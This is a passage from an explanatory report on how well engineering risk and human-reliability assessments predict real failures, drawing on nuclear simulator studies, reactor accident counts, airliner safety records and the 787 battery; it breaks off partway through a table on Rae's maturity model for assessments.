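An analyst's estimate can be far from the truth without misleading anyone if the stated error range is wide enough. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of plant systems, which their co-author Aniello Amendola described in 1986. In that exercise, individual teams gave error ranges that were significantly narrower than the spread of best estimates across the teams.

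This is a sign of overconfidence, whatever the true value is. Suppose ten teams make independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, and each team knows that size. A 90% error range is then about 3.3 standard deviations wide, and the ten best estimates span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so the two widths should be nearly equal. If the teams share data, their estimates should lie closer together, which makes narrow error ranges even harder to justify.

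The teams may have meant their error ranges to cover only random variation in equipment failures, not doubt about the choice of model or database. That is a legitimate calculation, but a regulator who reads such a range as the total uncertainty will trust the estimate too much.

The exercise was one of several that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised in the 1980s. In the *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*, ten teams analysed the backup water supply of Germany's Grohnde reactor. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in another exercise, on human error, which Poucet (1988) described in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*. The later international study differed, according to *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study*, because it compared predictions with data instead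 of only with each other.

### Predicting nuclear crews

Predictions from human reliability analysis (HRA) are easier to check than estimates of how often a tank will burst, because researchers can put operators in a simulator and count their failures. In 2006, fourteen crews of licensed operators faced simulated emergencies at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, and thirteen teams of analysts predicted how the crews would perform. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supported the work and published its conclusions in *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014).

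To prevent bias, the organisers did not tell the crews which emergencies to expect, and the analysts made their predictions without seeing the crews' results. The researchers who scored the crews did not see the predictions, and those who assessed the predictions saw the crews' results only after finishing their reviews.

The teams used thirteen methods between them, according to Forester, Lois and colleagues in *Lessons Learned on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods from the International HRA Empirical Study*. The teams received the procedures, descriptions of the emergencies and information about the crews. For each action, they had to estimate the probability of failure, name the factors that would influence the crews, and describe what they expected to happen.

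The crews faced two kinds of emergency, each in a simple and a complicated version. Both involved the steam generators, in which radioactive water from the reactor flows through thin tubes and boils separate, clean water. In one, a tube broke and the crew had to find and isolate the leaking generator. In the other, the supply of clean water failed and the crew had to start "bleed and feed", a last-resort way to cool the reactor by pumping water in and letting it out through relief valves.

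The failure counts below come from *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016). The 90% ranges for the underlying failure rate are based on the Jeffreys prior, a standard neutral starting assumption that the researchers also used.

| Action | Crews that failed | 90% range | How the predictions compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut off a leaking relief valve within five minutes, while its indicator wrongly reads "closed" | 7 of 7 | 77–100% | Many too low |
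| Isolate the leaking generator, with radiation readings missing | 7 of 14 | 29–71% | Many too low |
| Isolate the leaking generator, with radiation readings working | 1 of 14 | 1–25% | Mostly within the range |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators boil dry, with two water gauges stuck | 7 of 10 | 44–88% | Many too low, though nearly all above 10% |
| Start bleed and feed within 25 minutes after missing that deadline | 0 of 7 | 0.03–23% | Many too high |

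(The NRC's summary states that every crew isolated the generator in the simple version, whereas the later paper counts one failure.)

The analysts recognised that the hardest actions were hard, but many underestimated how often crews would fail. These errors were much smaller than those in the Therac-25 analysis. When half of all crews fail, a predicted failure rate of 10% is only a factor of five too low.

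Misleading instruments caused much of the trouble. The seven crews whose relief valve indicator wrongly read "closed" all failed to shut off the leak in time, while the other seven, who saw the correct reading, all succeeded. In the water emergency, the procedure called for bleed and feed when the level in two of the three generators fell below 12%. Two gauges had stuck slightly above 12%, so crews who followed the text literally could wait for a reading that those gauges would never show.

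The NRC found that analysts often assumed detailed emergency procedures would lead most crews through the same steps. They considered how a crew would diagnose the problem at the start, but neglected the decisions it would make while working through the procedures. In the simulator, crews took different paths through the same instructions, and some missed trends visible on their screens. Boeing made a similar mistake when it assumed that pilots would promptly recognise a runaway stabilizer.

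Other analysts correctly identified what would trouble the crews but gave a probability that did not reflect it. How analysts classified a task could also change their estimate. Forester, Lois and colleagues point out that SPAR-H, a widely used method, has a starting failure rate for diagnosis ten times its rate for carrying out an action. An analyst who decided that an action needed no further diagnosis therefore left out the larger part of the estimate.

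The predictions for the second chance at bleed and feed were instead too pessimistic. Analysts usually assume that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again. In the simulator, all seven crews that missed the first deadline started bleed and feed soon afterwards, as further signs of trouble appeared.

This makes the errors difficult to correct with a simple safety factor. Multiplying every estimate by five would have improved many estimates for the hardest actions but worsened those for the second chance. No method was consistently too cautious or too optimistic, although regulators often assume that some methods are reliably cautious.

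The teams also disagreed with each other. Even without the highest and lowest predictions, the estimates for a single action differed by a factor of 30 to 100 in the tube emergencies and by about 10 in the water emergencies. The teams ranked the actions less consistently than the ASSURANCE teams ranked their accidents. As a group, these teams separated the hardest actions from the easier ones, but many individual analyses put the actions in the wrong order or gave very different tasks nearly the same probability.

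The smaller spread in predictions for the water emergencies may reflect learning. The teams made these predictions after discussing their results for the tube emergencies, and some paid more attention to how crews would think. But the water emergencies also involved a single task with different deadlines, and many teams used the same formula to connect one failure with the next. The study cannot separate these explanations.

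### When teams use the same method

In the international study, only SPAR-H had two teams using it, so for most disagreements the organisers could not tell whether the methods or the analysts were the cause. The American study gave each method to at least two teams. Nine teams used four methods, one of them in a hybrid version, to predict how four crews would handle three emergencies at a US plant's training simulator. This time the analysts could visit the plant, interview trainers and watch a crew at work, as they would for a real risk assessment.

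All four crews failed at the hardest action, protecting the seals of the reactor's coolant pumps after a loss of cooling. Three of the four failed to control a broken tube that followed a loss of water. All four started bleed and feed, and all three crews that faced a simple tube break handled it successfully. On the hardest action, the teams using three of the four methods tended to predict too low a failure rate. The exception was ASEP, an older and simpler method from 1987. This result comes from two teams and four crews, so it is weak evidence that ASEP is better.

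*Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) reports that, for most actions, estimates from teams using the same method differed by about a factor of ten or less. SPAR-H was less consistent than the other methods. Most teams ranked the actions correctly, apart from some confusion between the two hardest, and all nine identified the easiest. The results were better than in the international study. Visiting the plant may have helped, but some analysts had taken part in the earlier study and most knew its results.

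*The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) found that teams using the same method could reach similar probabilities of failure while disagreeing about why the crews would fail. One team might expect the crews to misunderstand the situation, and another might expect them to understand it but carry out the response badly. A plant would need to know the reason as well as the probability, because it would address the first problem with clearer instruments or diagnostic training, and the second with simpler controls or more practice.

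Many of the differences came from decisions the methods left to the analyst. Teams divided a task into steps differently and estimated different times for each step. They drew different conclusions from the same trainers. Some gave crews credit for noticing and correcting their own mistakes, while others left this out to be cautious. One team misunderstood which failure it was supposed to predict.

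### Limits of the tests

The simulated emergencies were unusually difficult, partly because the researchers wanted to see some failures. They also set stricter deadlines than a normal risk assessment would. Several crews counted as failures completed the action after the deadline and brought the plant under control. The failure counts are therefore a poor guide to how often real crews would let an emergency become an accident.

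The analysts in the international study could not visit the simulator or interview the operators, and some thought this seriously limited their work. The ASSURANCE teams had little contact with plant staff, and their project excluded human and managerial factors. Each project also covered only one narrow kind of problem. Neither tested whether analysts can find hazards in a new technology, which the Therac-25 analysis failed to do.

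Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on this scale since 2020. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, which cites a conference from late 2020, still refers to the international study. The evidence is therefore old, and newer methods may do better, but nobody seems to have shown this in a similar blind comparison.

The most serious limit is that fourteen crews are too few to test predictions about rare errors well. When none of the fourteen fails, the 90% range for the failure rate runs from about 0.01% to 13%. Almost any reasonable prediction falls inside that range, so a match with the data is weak evidence that the prediction is accurate. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts, or more than 200 for each crew.

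Analysts also disagreed most about an action that should rarely go wrong. In the American study, the nine teams' estimates for the simple tube break differed by a factor of about 1,000. Liao and colleagues think this reflects a lack of consensus about how often crews fail when conditions are good. Three crews succeeded at the action, but their results could not show which estimate was right.

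## Predicted and actual accident rates in reactors and airliners

The inquiries into the Therac-25, Fukushima Daiichi and the 737 MAX don't show how often analysts wrongly clear a system, because these three could be out of ten approved systems or 10,000. Estimating that rate also requires counting all the systems analysts approved and how long people have used them. Reactors and airliners have decades of such records, long enough to reveal some of the rare failures that a simulator study with fourteen crews could not.

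### Counting damaged reactors

Risk assessments of reactors usually report a core-damage frequency, an estimate of how often, per year of one reactor's operation, the fuel will overheat badly enough to threaten a serious release of radioactive material. The US NRC wants this estimate to be below 10⁻⁴, and India's guideline for new plants is 10⁻⁵. By the end of 2024 the world's reactors had run for about 20,200 reactor-years, according to the IAEA's *International Status and Prospects for Nuclear Power 2025* (2025). A frequency of 10⁻⁴ implies about two core-damage accidents in that time, and 10⁻⁵ implies 0.2.

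The number of actual accidents depends on which ones are counted. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) lists six that melted fuel in commercial reactors: two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), then Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and Fukushima Daiichi (2011), where fuel melted in three reactors. Other counts add accidents in early and experimental reactors, or include only the three most famous accidents. No reactor has suffered core damage since 2011, so these counts are still current, and the table divides each by 20,200 reactor-years. The last two columns give the chance of at least that many accidents if the true frequency had been 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

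| What counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year | Chance at 10⁻⁴ | Chance at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, including early and experimental ones | 11 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | – | – |
| Commercial reactors | 8 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | – | – |
| Accidents at commercial plants | 6 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7% | 1 in 13 million |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 33% | 0.1% |

The first two rows have no percentages because the calculation assumes independent accidents, and one tsunami destroyed all three Fukushima reactors. Those three losses are therefore not three separate pieces of evidence against a prediction. Raju considers it incorrect to count Fukushima as one accident, which is fair for estimating how many reactors will melt down per year of operation.

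A frequency of 10⁻⁵ for past reactors is untenable whichever of these accident counts is used. A frequency of 10⁻⁴ looks too low if all six accidents are counted, but reasonable if only three are.

The choice of designs matters even more. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, compare published estimates that range from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³. The highest covers only boiling-water reactors with the same broad types of containment as Fukushima's, a group that had three meltdowns in 1,900 reactor-years. Choosing that group after the accident, because the accident happened there, repeats the selection problem on a smaller scale. One could also leave out Chernobyl and Saint-Laurent, whose graphite-based designs differ greatly from most reactors now running, but one would then also have to leave out the years those designs ran without accidents.

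Reactors may also have become safer. They ran for nearly 5,000 reactor-years between the end of 2012 and the end of 2024 without core damage. The chance of this would be 14% at the rate Raju calculated from the six accidents, one in about 2,500 reactor-years, and 61% at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The record therefore slightly favours the lower rate.

### Whether the record refutes the predictions

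Raju mainly disputes the much lower figures that companies have given for newer reactors. Areva estimated 7 × 10⁻⁷ for its EPR, Westinghouse 5 × 10⁻⁷ for its AP1000, and India's nuclear operator 10⁻⁷ for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. Even under assumptions that favour the industry, Raju estimates a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true frequency is 10⁻⁷ or lower. Raju reaches much the same conclusion if safety improves exponentially over time.

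This is overwhelming evidence against a rate of 10⁻⁷ for the reactors that have run so far. It is weaker evidence about the EPR or the AP1000, because all six accidents involved older designs. But operating experience cannot confirm the companies' figures for these newer designs. If Westinghouse is right, a hundred AP1000s running for sixty years would be expected to have 0.003 core-damage accidents. They would very probably have none even if the true rate were ten times Westinghouse's figure.

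Many of the accidents also had no earlier prediction to compare them with. The first comprehensive risk assessment of nuclear plants, the NRC's Reactor Safety Study, appeared in 1975, six years after the first Saint-Laurent accident. It implied a core-damage frequency of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. The Three Mile Island accident happened three and a half years later. The United States had roughly sixty reactors during that period, so the study implied about a 1% chance of a core-damage accident.

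The study's numbers had critics from the start. *Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) recounts that Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had worked on earlier studies, thought it would be "charlatanism" to predict such probabilities from so little data. In January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, the NRC itself said it did not consider the study's estimates of overall risk reliable.

However, the same study was a much better guide to how an accident would happen than to how often. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the study found that small leaks could matter more. It also drew attention to human error and to the backup systems that supply water to the steam generators. At Three Mile Island, the water supply to the steam generators failed, coolant leaked through a stuck valve, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling.

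### How the NRC's analysts reply

Siu and colleagues defended the NRC's risk assessments after critics used Fukushima to attack them. They argue that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as "exchangeable", as if they had the same design and operated under the same conditions. But risk estimates for American boiling-water reactors alone differ by more than a factor of ten, and owners have made many changes since Three Mile Island, some prompted by risk assessments.

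They also deny that risk assessments predict the future. An assessment of two dice gives seven as the most likely total, but a roll of twelve does not refute it. The NRC often uses the assessments to compare a plant's estimated risk before and after a proposed change, and many errors largely cancel out because they affect both calculations equally.

The American record is at least compatible with the estimates. Assessments of 61 American reactors, most of them done in 2008 or later, give core-damage frequencies from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a median of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The country had one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the frequency had always been 5 × 10⁻⁵, the chance of at least one accident in that time would have been about 17%. Siu and colleagues calculate from the single accident that the true frequency has a 90% range of about 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴,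 which includes the median estimate but also frequencies many times higher.

The point about exchangeability is correct, but the estimates can still be tested. Even if every reactor is different, one can add up their individual estimates and compare the total with the number of accidents. Siu and colleagues add up the estimates, and their total implies about a 5% chance of a core-damage accident somewhere in the United States in ten years. But ten years without such an accident would be weak evidence for the estimates, because the chance of that is 95% if they are right and 77% if the true frequency is the historical one in 3,840.

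*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) adds that if accidents at other reactors are not evidence about a plant's safety, then accident-free years at those reactors are not evidence either. *In the Shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) objects to dismissing Fukushima as the result of a freak event, because that assumes engineers have anticipated all the other freak events. Five months after Fukushima, an earthquake in Virginia exceeded what the designers of the North Anna plant had allowed for. The plant shut down safely, which is evidence for the margins in its design but not for the designers' estimate of how strong an earthquake it might face.

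Siu and colleagues concede that the assessments have a large gap. Published error ranges typically span a factor of ten or more but usually cover only uncertain inputs such as failure rates. They leave out doubts about the model and about missing scenarios. Doubt about missing scenarios is the completeness uncertainty that mattered so much in the fault-tree example.

The calculations are more accurate for individual safety systems than for whole reactors. The NRC compared predicted and observed reliability for five types of safety system. The figures agreed reasonably well for four types, and the fifth had too little operating data for a proper comparison. These systems are used or tested often enough for engineers to correct their reliability estimates, which nobody can do for a whole reactor's core-damage frequency.

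In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), including an engineer from a Swiss nuclear plant, consider risk assessment weakest at quantifying a reactor's total risk. They recommend combining it with statistics from experience.

### The airliner record

Airliners provide far more data. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million for 2012–2016. In 2025 there were eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or one per 4.8 million. With so few accidents, a single year's rate can easily differ that much from the five-year rate by chance.

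If the average flight lasts two hours, the five-year figure is about 9 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour. This rate includes accidents caused by weather, collisions and pilot error, yet it is about the same as the 10⁻⁷ that Concorde's regulators allowed for all catastrophic system failures combined. Unless airliners have been implausibly lucky, the rate of catastrophic system failures must be well below that limit.

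This does not show that manufacturers estimated each failure correctly, because a good average can include a few bad estimates. Nor is the good average due to design alone. Over the same five years, African airlines had 5.37 jet accidents of all kinds per million flights, while North Asian airlines had 0.14. Differences in the aircraft seem unlikely to explain much of this nearly 40-fold gap, so most of it presumably comes from differences in maintenance, training, airports and air traffic control.

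The 737 MAX was an exception, with a much higher rate of fatal crashes. It entered service in May 2017. If the fleet grew steadily, reaching 237 aircraft by the time of the Lion Air crash, and each aircraft made four flights a day, the MAX had made roughly 400,000 flights when regulators grounded it. Its two fatal crashes would then amount to one per 200,000 flights, about 28 times the worldwide rate for 2021–2025. At three or five flights a day, the rate would be about one per 160,000 or one per 260,000. These estimates somewhat overstate the underlying risk because the count stops just after a crash.

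### The 787 battery

Battery failures on the Boeing 787 allowed an unusually direct comparison between a predicted rate and actual experience. In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two of the aircraft within nine days, one parked in Boston and the other flying over Japan. The NTSB, which investigated the Boston failure, noted that Boeing had expected a battery to emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours when the two batteries failed.

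If Boeing's figure had been right, the expected number of failures in 100,000 hours would have been 0.01, and the chance of two or more would have been about 1 in 20,000. The observed rate was at least 200 times the predicted maximum. Two events don't establish the true rate precisely, but they justify rejecting the prediction unless someone had extremely strong reasons to believe it.

Boeing had considered a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells and concluded from tests that the damage would not spread to the other cells, but in Boston it did. The FAA grounded the 787 until Boeing had changed the battery and enclosed it in a steel case that vents smoke and gases outside the aircraft. Investigators still did not know exactly what had started the short circuits, but the case was designed to work whatever the cause.

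### Why testing cannot settle the question

Boeing could not have verified its figure by running batteries for long enough before the first flight, and the targets for catastrophic failures are far stricter. Suppose failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour, a test must run without failure until that chance falls to 5%:

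e^(−10⁻⁹ × T) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

That is about 340,000 years. A single failure along the way would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Testing many copies at once shortens the test, but a thousand airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would still need a thousand years to show that one function meets the claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The same fleet could show in about ten years that its total rate of catastrophic failures is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Airline service can therefore test the overall safety of a common type of aircraft, but usually not the rate claimed for one of its functions.

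Engineers get around this by testing parts separately and multiplying their failure probabilities. Showing that a component fails no more than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours of testing, which a hundred copies can complete in just over four months. The calculated probability of two such components failing in the same hour is then 10⁻¹⁰, as with the sensors in the cockpit display example. According to Raju, General Electric argued in 1966 that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance per year of a catastrophe because each of three major subsystems would fail only once a century. Raju makes a similar calculation for Fukushima's 13 backup generators, twelve of which the tsunami disabled at once. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, twelve would fail together about once in 100 billion years.

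A failure-free record also justifies less confidence than people tend to expect. If someone starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and a machine then runs for 10,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 10,000 without failing is only one half.

### Downer's aviation paradox

If nobody can test these numbers beforehand, the excellent record of airliners is hard to explain. Downer, a sociologist, calls this the aviation paradox.

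His argument starts with the pre-certification tests in which engineers fire dead birds into running engines to see whether the engines survive. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still disagree about the right species, number and speed, and no test can reproduce every flock that an engine might meet. Differences between the tests and real bird strikes hardly matter to a claim that something works 99% of the time, but they can undermine a claim that it fails only once in a billion hours.

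Downer concludes that aviation does not really depend on the calculations. The FAA in effect looks at how earlier aircraft performed, checks that the changes will not make things worse, and expects similar results. Three conditions make this possible:

- **Stable designs:** manufacturers have refined the same basic airliner for about seventy years. They adopted computerised flight controls and composite materials only after decades of military use.
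- **Long service:** thousands of similar aircraft fly for many hours a day, so even rare faults eventually appear.
- **Learning from failures:** investigators trace each accident to its cause, and manufacturers change the design. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1954, engineers learned that stress had concentrated at the corners of cut-outs in the cabin, which pressure tests had not revealed.

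There are only about 400 reactors, in several very different designs, and builders adapt even the same design to each site. Downer argues that nuclear regulators therefore have to rely on tests and models, whereas aviation regulators only appear to. Regulators of frontier AI would be in a similar position, because the technology changes quickly and has no long service record.

Concorde is his main example of what happens when aviation abandons established designs. Its speed required new wings, alloys and landing gear. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, with one fatal crash, in 2000. Its fatal crash rate per flight was more than 100 times the current worldwide rate, though accidents were more common in Concorde's time.

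However, one crash is weak evidence of the true rate. If Concorde's true rate had been one crash per million flights, it would still have had a 5% chance of crashing at least once in 50,000 flights. The 24 years before the crash were also weak evidence of safety. Even 50,000 flights without a crash would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the rate was below about one crash per 17,000 flights.

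The 787 battery fits Downer's account better, since large lithium-ion batteries were new to airliners and Boeing's prediction for them proved wrong almost immediately. But much of the rest of the aircraft was also new, including its mostly composite fuselage, and the 787 flew for more than thirteen years before its first fatal crash, in June 2025. Downer says composites were already familiar from military aircraft, although he acknowledges that many aviation engineers see them as a radical change. His theory explains very little if a change counts as radical only when it goes badly.

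The 737 MAX is a harder case for him because it revised an aircraft that had been in service since the 1960s, and most of that experience was irrelevant to MCAS in the form Boeing gave it. A stable design is reassuring only about the parts and conditions that really stay the same. AECL also discovered this when it reused software without the old interlocks.

Downer also does not show that the calculations contribute little. Every modern airliner has gone through both formal safety analysis and decades of refinement, so there is no comparison group that had only one. The analysis may find many faults before anyone flies, even if its final numbers are unreliable, as happened with the Reactor Safety Study. Downer's argument is strongest against treating 10⁻⁹ as a measurement.

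### When analysts overstated the danger

All these errors made systems look safer than they were. Analysts also make the opposite error, but the evidence for it is thin.

According to Siu and colleagues, early nuclear risk assessments relied on expert judgment to estimate how often events that could start an accident, such as a loss of cooling water, would occur. These estimates turned out to be too high once enough operating data became available. The overestimates were inputs to the assessments, and other errors may have outweighed them in the total risk estimate.

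Estimates of the harm a meltdown would cause have also fallen. In 2012 the NRC published simulations of severe accidents at two American plants, Peach Bottom and Surry. In these, radioactive material escaped later and in much smaller amounts than in a 1982 study for the agency, and caused essentially no early deaths from radiation. A difference between two calculations does not prove that the first was wrong, but Chernobyl provides some evidence from a real accident. Siu and colleagues note that nobody outside the plant died of acute radiation effects, although evacuation did not begin for at least ten hours. Early deaths are only part of the harm, because radiation can also cause cancers decades later.

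Critics of the industry can exaggerate too. Raju counts Three Mile Island among three accidents that released large amounts of radioactive material. Siu and colleagues put its release of iodine-131, a radioactive form of iodine, at 0.55 terabecquerels, compared with about 130,000 at Fukushima and 1.2 million at Chernobyl. Without Three Mile Island, Raju's count falls to two.

None of these examples clearly shows engineers wrongly warning that a whole system was unsafe. Such cases must exist, but they are hard to identify. If the owner fixes the machine in response to a warning, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Even when the owner ignores the warning and nothing happens, it may still have been right. Suppose TEPCO had built a higher seawall in 2009 against a wave that comes once in 1,000 years on average. The wall would have had a 96% chance of standing unused for the next forty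 years, and people would probably have called it a waste of money. To estimate how often warnings are wrong, researchers would need a list of engineers' recorded warnings that owners ignored, chosen without regard to what happened next.

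## What the failures have in common and where they differ

Accident rates show that analysts have sometimes been far too optimistic, but they don't show why. The reason matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the same analysts on a new question. The analysts' methods may have been unable to represent the danger, the analysts may have used good methods carelessly, or their employer may have set aside a correct result.

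In each of the three accidents, one assumption did most of the damage.

| | Therac-25 | Fukushima Daiichi | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive assumption | Testing had dealt with errors in the software | No large earthquake would occur in the trench off Fukushima | Pilots would quickly recognise and counter a false MCAS activation |
| Who made it | AECL's analysts, in 1983 | TEPCO, using the JSCE's 2002 method | Boeing, using FAA guidance |
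| Who disputed it beforehand | Nobody on record before the first overdose. Before the last four, a clinic's consultant and Canada's regulator asked for a position check independent of the computer | The government's earthquake headquarters in 2002, and TEPCO's own tsunami engineers in 2008 | Several Boeing engineers, mostly in the form of questions, from 2012 to 2016 |
| Would accepted practice have caught it? | Probably not the errors themselves, but standard hardware interlocks would have made them much less dangerous | Japanese practice did not. The usual allowance for events rarer than any on record might have | Partly. FAA guidance allowed the assumption, but a new fault study after the 2016 redesign would probably have exposed it |

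All three assumptions were inputs, so the calculations based on them could be correct and still mislead. Each assumption also saved the company money. Without these assumptions, AECL would have needed interlocks, TEPCO a wall or higher generators, and Boeing a second sensor for MCAS and perhaps simulator training for pilots. The savings are grounds for suspicion but don't prove bad faith, because a cheaper design is often safe enough.

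The companies differed in how easily they could have checked their hazard analyses. Boeing could have fed a false sensor reading into a simulator it was already using. AECL could have hired someone to inspect the code, although the inspection it eventually paid for gave little confidence. TEPCO had to decide what to do about a danger that experts disputed, and it had no test that would settle the dispute.

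### Limits of the method

Hazard analysis may be poor at dealing with software, people and rare natural events. Rae and colleagues cite a study by Suokas and Pyy, who compared the hazard analyses of several chemical plants with later accidents and incidents there. The analysts had missed a significant number of hazards. They did best on physical failures and worst on problems of management and design.

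AECL's analysts could have added a box to the Therac-25 fault tree for "programming error selects wrong mode". This would not have revealed the error in the code, and nobody had a sound way to estimate its probability, but they could have written "unknown" and asked for an interlock. Rae and colleagues report that George Apostolakis, a defender of risk assessment, even considers omitting software from an assessment a merit, because models of software failure lack validity. Omitting it is reasonable if readers know about the omission. AECL recorded its assumption, but anyone who saw only "Computer selects wrong energy" beside 10⁻¹¹ would think the figure covered software.

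The method's limits explain less about Fukushima. The JSCE's calculation predicted severe flooding once engineers entered a large earthquake in the right place. The method's weakness was that engineers had to either include a disputed earthquake in full or leave it out.

Boeing's analysts found the MCAS hazard, but aviation rules gave them a poor way to deal with its consequences. Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, quotes a rule that analysts who combine a failure with an operational event must make sure the two are independent. Rose asks whether an uncommanded MCAS activation is independent of flight outside the normal range of conditions. It may well not be, since MCAS could itself push the aircraft out of that range.

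### Careless work and overruled work

AECL is the clearest case of a method applied badly, since it left figures unexplained and did little software testing. Boeing also did poor work by not redoing its analysis after making MCAS more powerful. TEPCO's engineers seem to have used the standard method competently in both 2002 and 2008.

The main failure at TEPCO in 2008 came after the analysis, when a manager postponed action on it. The engineers conceded that the basis for their model was weak, however, so the manager was not simply ignoring the facts. Boeing limited what the FAA knew by playing down how new MCAS was and apparently not sharing the ten-second test result. AECL had no sound analysis to overrule in 1983, but in 1985 it did not install the independent check that the regulator wanted.

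How much to trust an engineer's judgment depends on which explanation is right. If the method cannot handle software, even a careful and honest engineer's clearance of a software-driven machine deserves little trust, while a warning that nobody has shown the machine to be safe deserves more. If the analysts were careless, outsiders need a way to check their work before relying on their conclusions. If a company overruled or withheld good analysis, its engineers knew more than its official documents suggest, and outsiders should ask to see what the engineers originally wrote.

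Dissent inside a company is evidence of its engineers' skill and of a fault in the institution. TEPCO's engineers used ordinary tools to predict the flood nearly three years before it happened, but the company kept running the plant on a flood estimate of about 6 m. Judging the engineers by that official figure would underrate them.

Engineers were the dissenters in only some of these cases. When Boeing engineers asked about a faulty sensor, their own colleagues reassured them. A society of civil engineers produced the method that left out the earthquake. Dissent shows that some engineers could see the danger, but not that a typical engineer would have, or that outsiders could have known at the time which engineers to believe.

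### How experts disown failures

After an accident, people who want to protect the credibility of hazard analysis can argue that the failure does not count against it. In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer sorts such arguments into four kinds and answers each:

- **The assessment did not fail.** The wave was beyond the design basis, so the plant did what its designers had promised. The American Nuclear Society wrote that the outcome "could actually be considered a 'success'". Downer replies that choosing the design basis is part of the assessment.
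- **The failure is irrelevant elsewhere.** The reactors were old and Japan's regulator was weak. But an American company had designed them, 23 American plants used the same type, and regulators in several countries had approved it.
- **People broke the rules.** The assessment would have held if everyone had complied. Downer answers that people always break some rules, and that no rulebook covers every situation. An assessment that ignores this is wrong in the same way as one that miscounts earthquakes.
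- **Experts have fixed the problem.** Analysts have found the mistake and corrected it. Downer accepts that assessments improve, but says nobody can know by how much. Wide safety margins allow for errors in known quantities and may not help against a cause that nobody thought of.

The same arguments appear in the other two cases. Blaming the Ethiopian pilots amounts to arguing that someone broke the rules, and people point out that software safety was new in 1983 to suggest that the Therac-25 is irrelevant to mature fields. Putting an argument in one of Downer's categories does not refute it, and he grants that all four contain some truth.

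One way to judge a claim that a failure is irrelevant to another system is to ask whether the difference between the systems affects the outcome. In 1983 the head of the IAEA's safety division said that the design of Chernobyl's reactors made an accident like Three Mile Island "practically impossible", but one of them exploded three years later. The difference between the Therac-20 and the Therac-25 did affect the outcome, because the older machine's interlocks made the same programming error harmless.

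In *Is Nuclear Power Safe?* (2022), Collins, who worked in Britain's nuclear industry, replies to Downer that every collapsed dam or bridge was also a failed assessment. He counts 1,645 dam failures in the United States since 1848, and notes that engineers responded by building better dams. This is a good argument for continuing to build reactors if their benefits justify the risk, but it does not support the very small probabilities. Collins agrees with Downer that nobody can calculate a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, because nobody can list every scenario. He guesses that the lowest frequency anyone can calculate is around 10⁻⁴.

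Downer and Collins disagree more about emergency planning. Downer argues that tiny probabilities gave governments and companies a reason not to prepare for meltdowns. Fukushima Daiichi's emergency plans did not mention cooling the core with seawater, according to the plant's former safety manager. Collins rejects the charge that such planning is insincere, citing at least 35 nuclear emergency exercises a year in mainland Britain. But he accepts that Britain, by improving its arrangements after Fukushima, tacitly admitted that they had fallen short. An overconfident clearance can thus let a dangerous machine operate and also leave people unprepared when it fails.

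### Telling good analyses from bad

Another defence is that bad analyses are not evidence against good ones. This is logically correct, since AECL's careless fault tree does not make anyone else's wrong. According to Rae and colleagues, Apostolakis argued in 2004 that quantifying risks helps engineers rank them, combine knowledge from different fields and find gaps, even if the total is unreliable. He relied on quality reviews to separate good assessments from bad ones.

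Rae and colleagues also think that well-made assessments probably lead to safer systems. But they reply that distinguishing well-made assessments from poor ones is useful only if reviewers can do it before an accident, and they call this kind of review "a black art". There is little evidence of how well reviewers find errors by reading an assessment.

Rae and colleagues built a maturity model to make review more systematic. It groups 78 possible flaws into four levels, and an assessment qualifies for a level only if it has none of the flaws from the levels below.

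| Level | What it means | Example of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrepeatable | The record is too incomplete for anyone to judge the work | No information about where the data came from |
| 2. Invalid | The flaws create much more uncertainty than the assessment set out to measure | The analysts left out software or human actions |
| 3. Valid but inaccurate | The flaws create about as much uncertainty as was there already | The analysts wrongly treated failures as independent |
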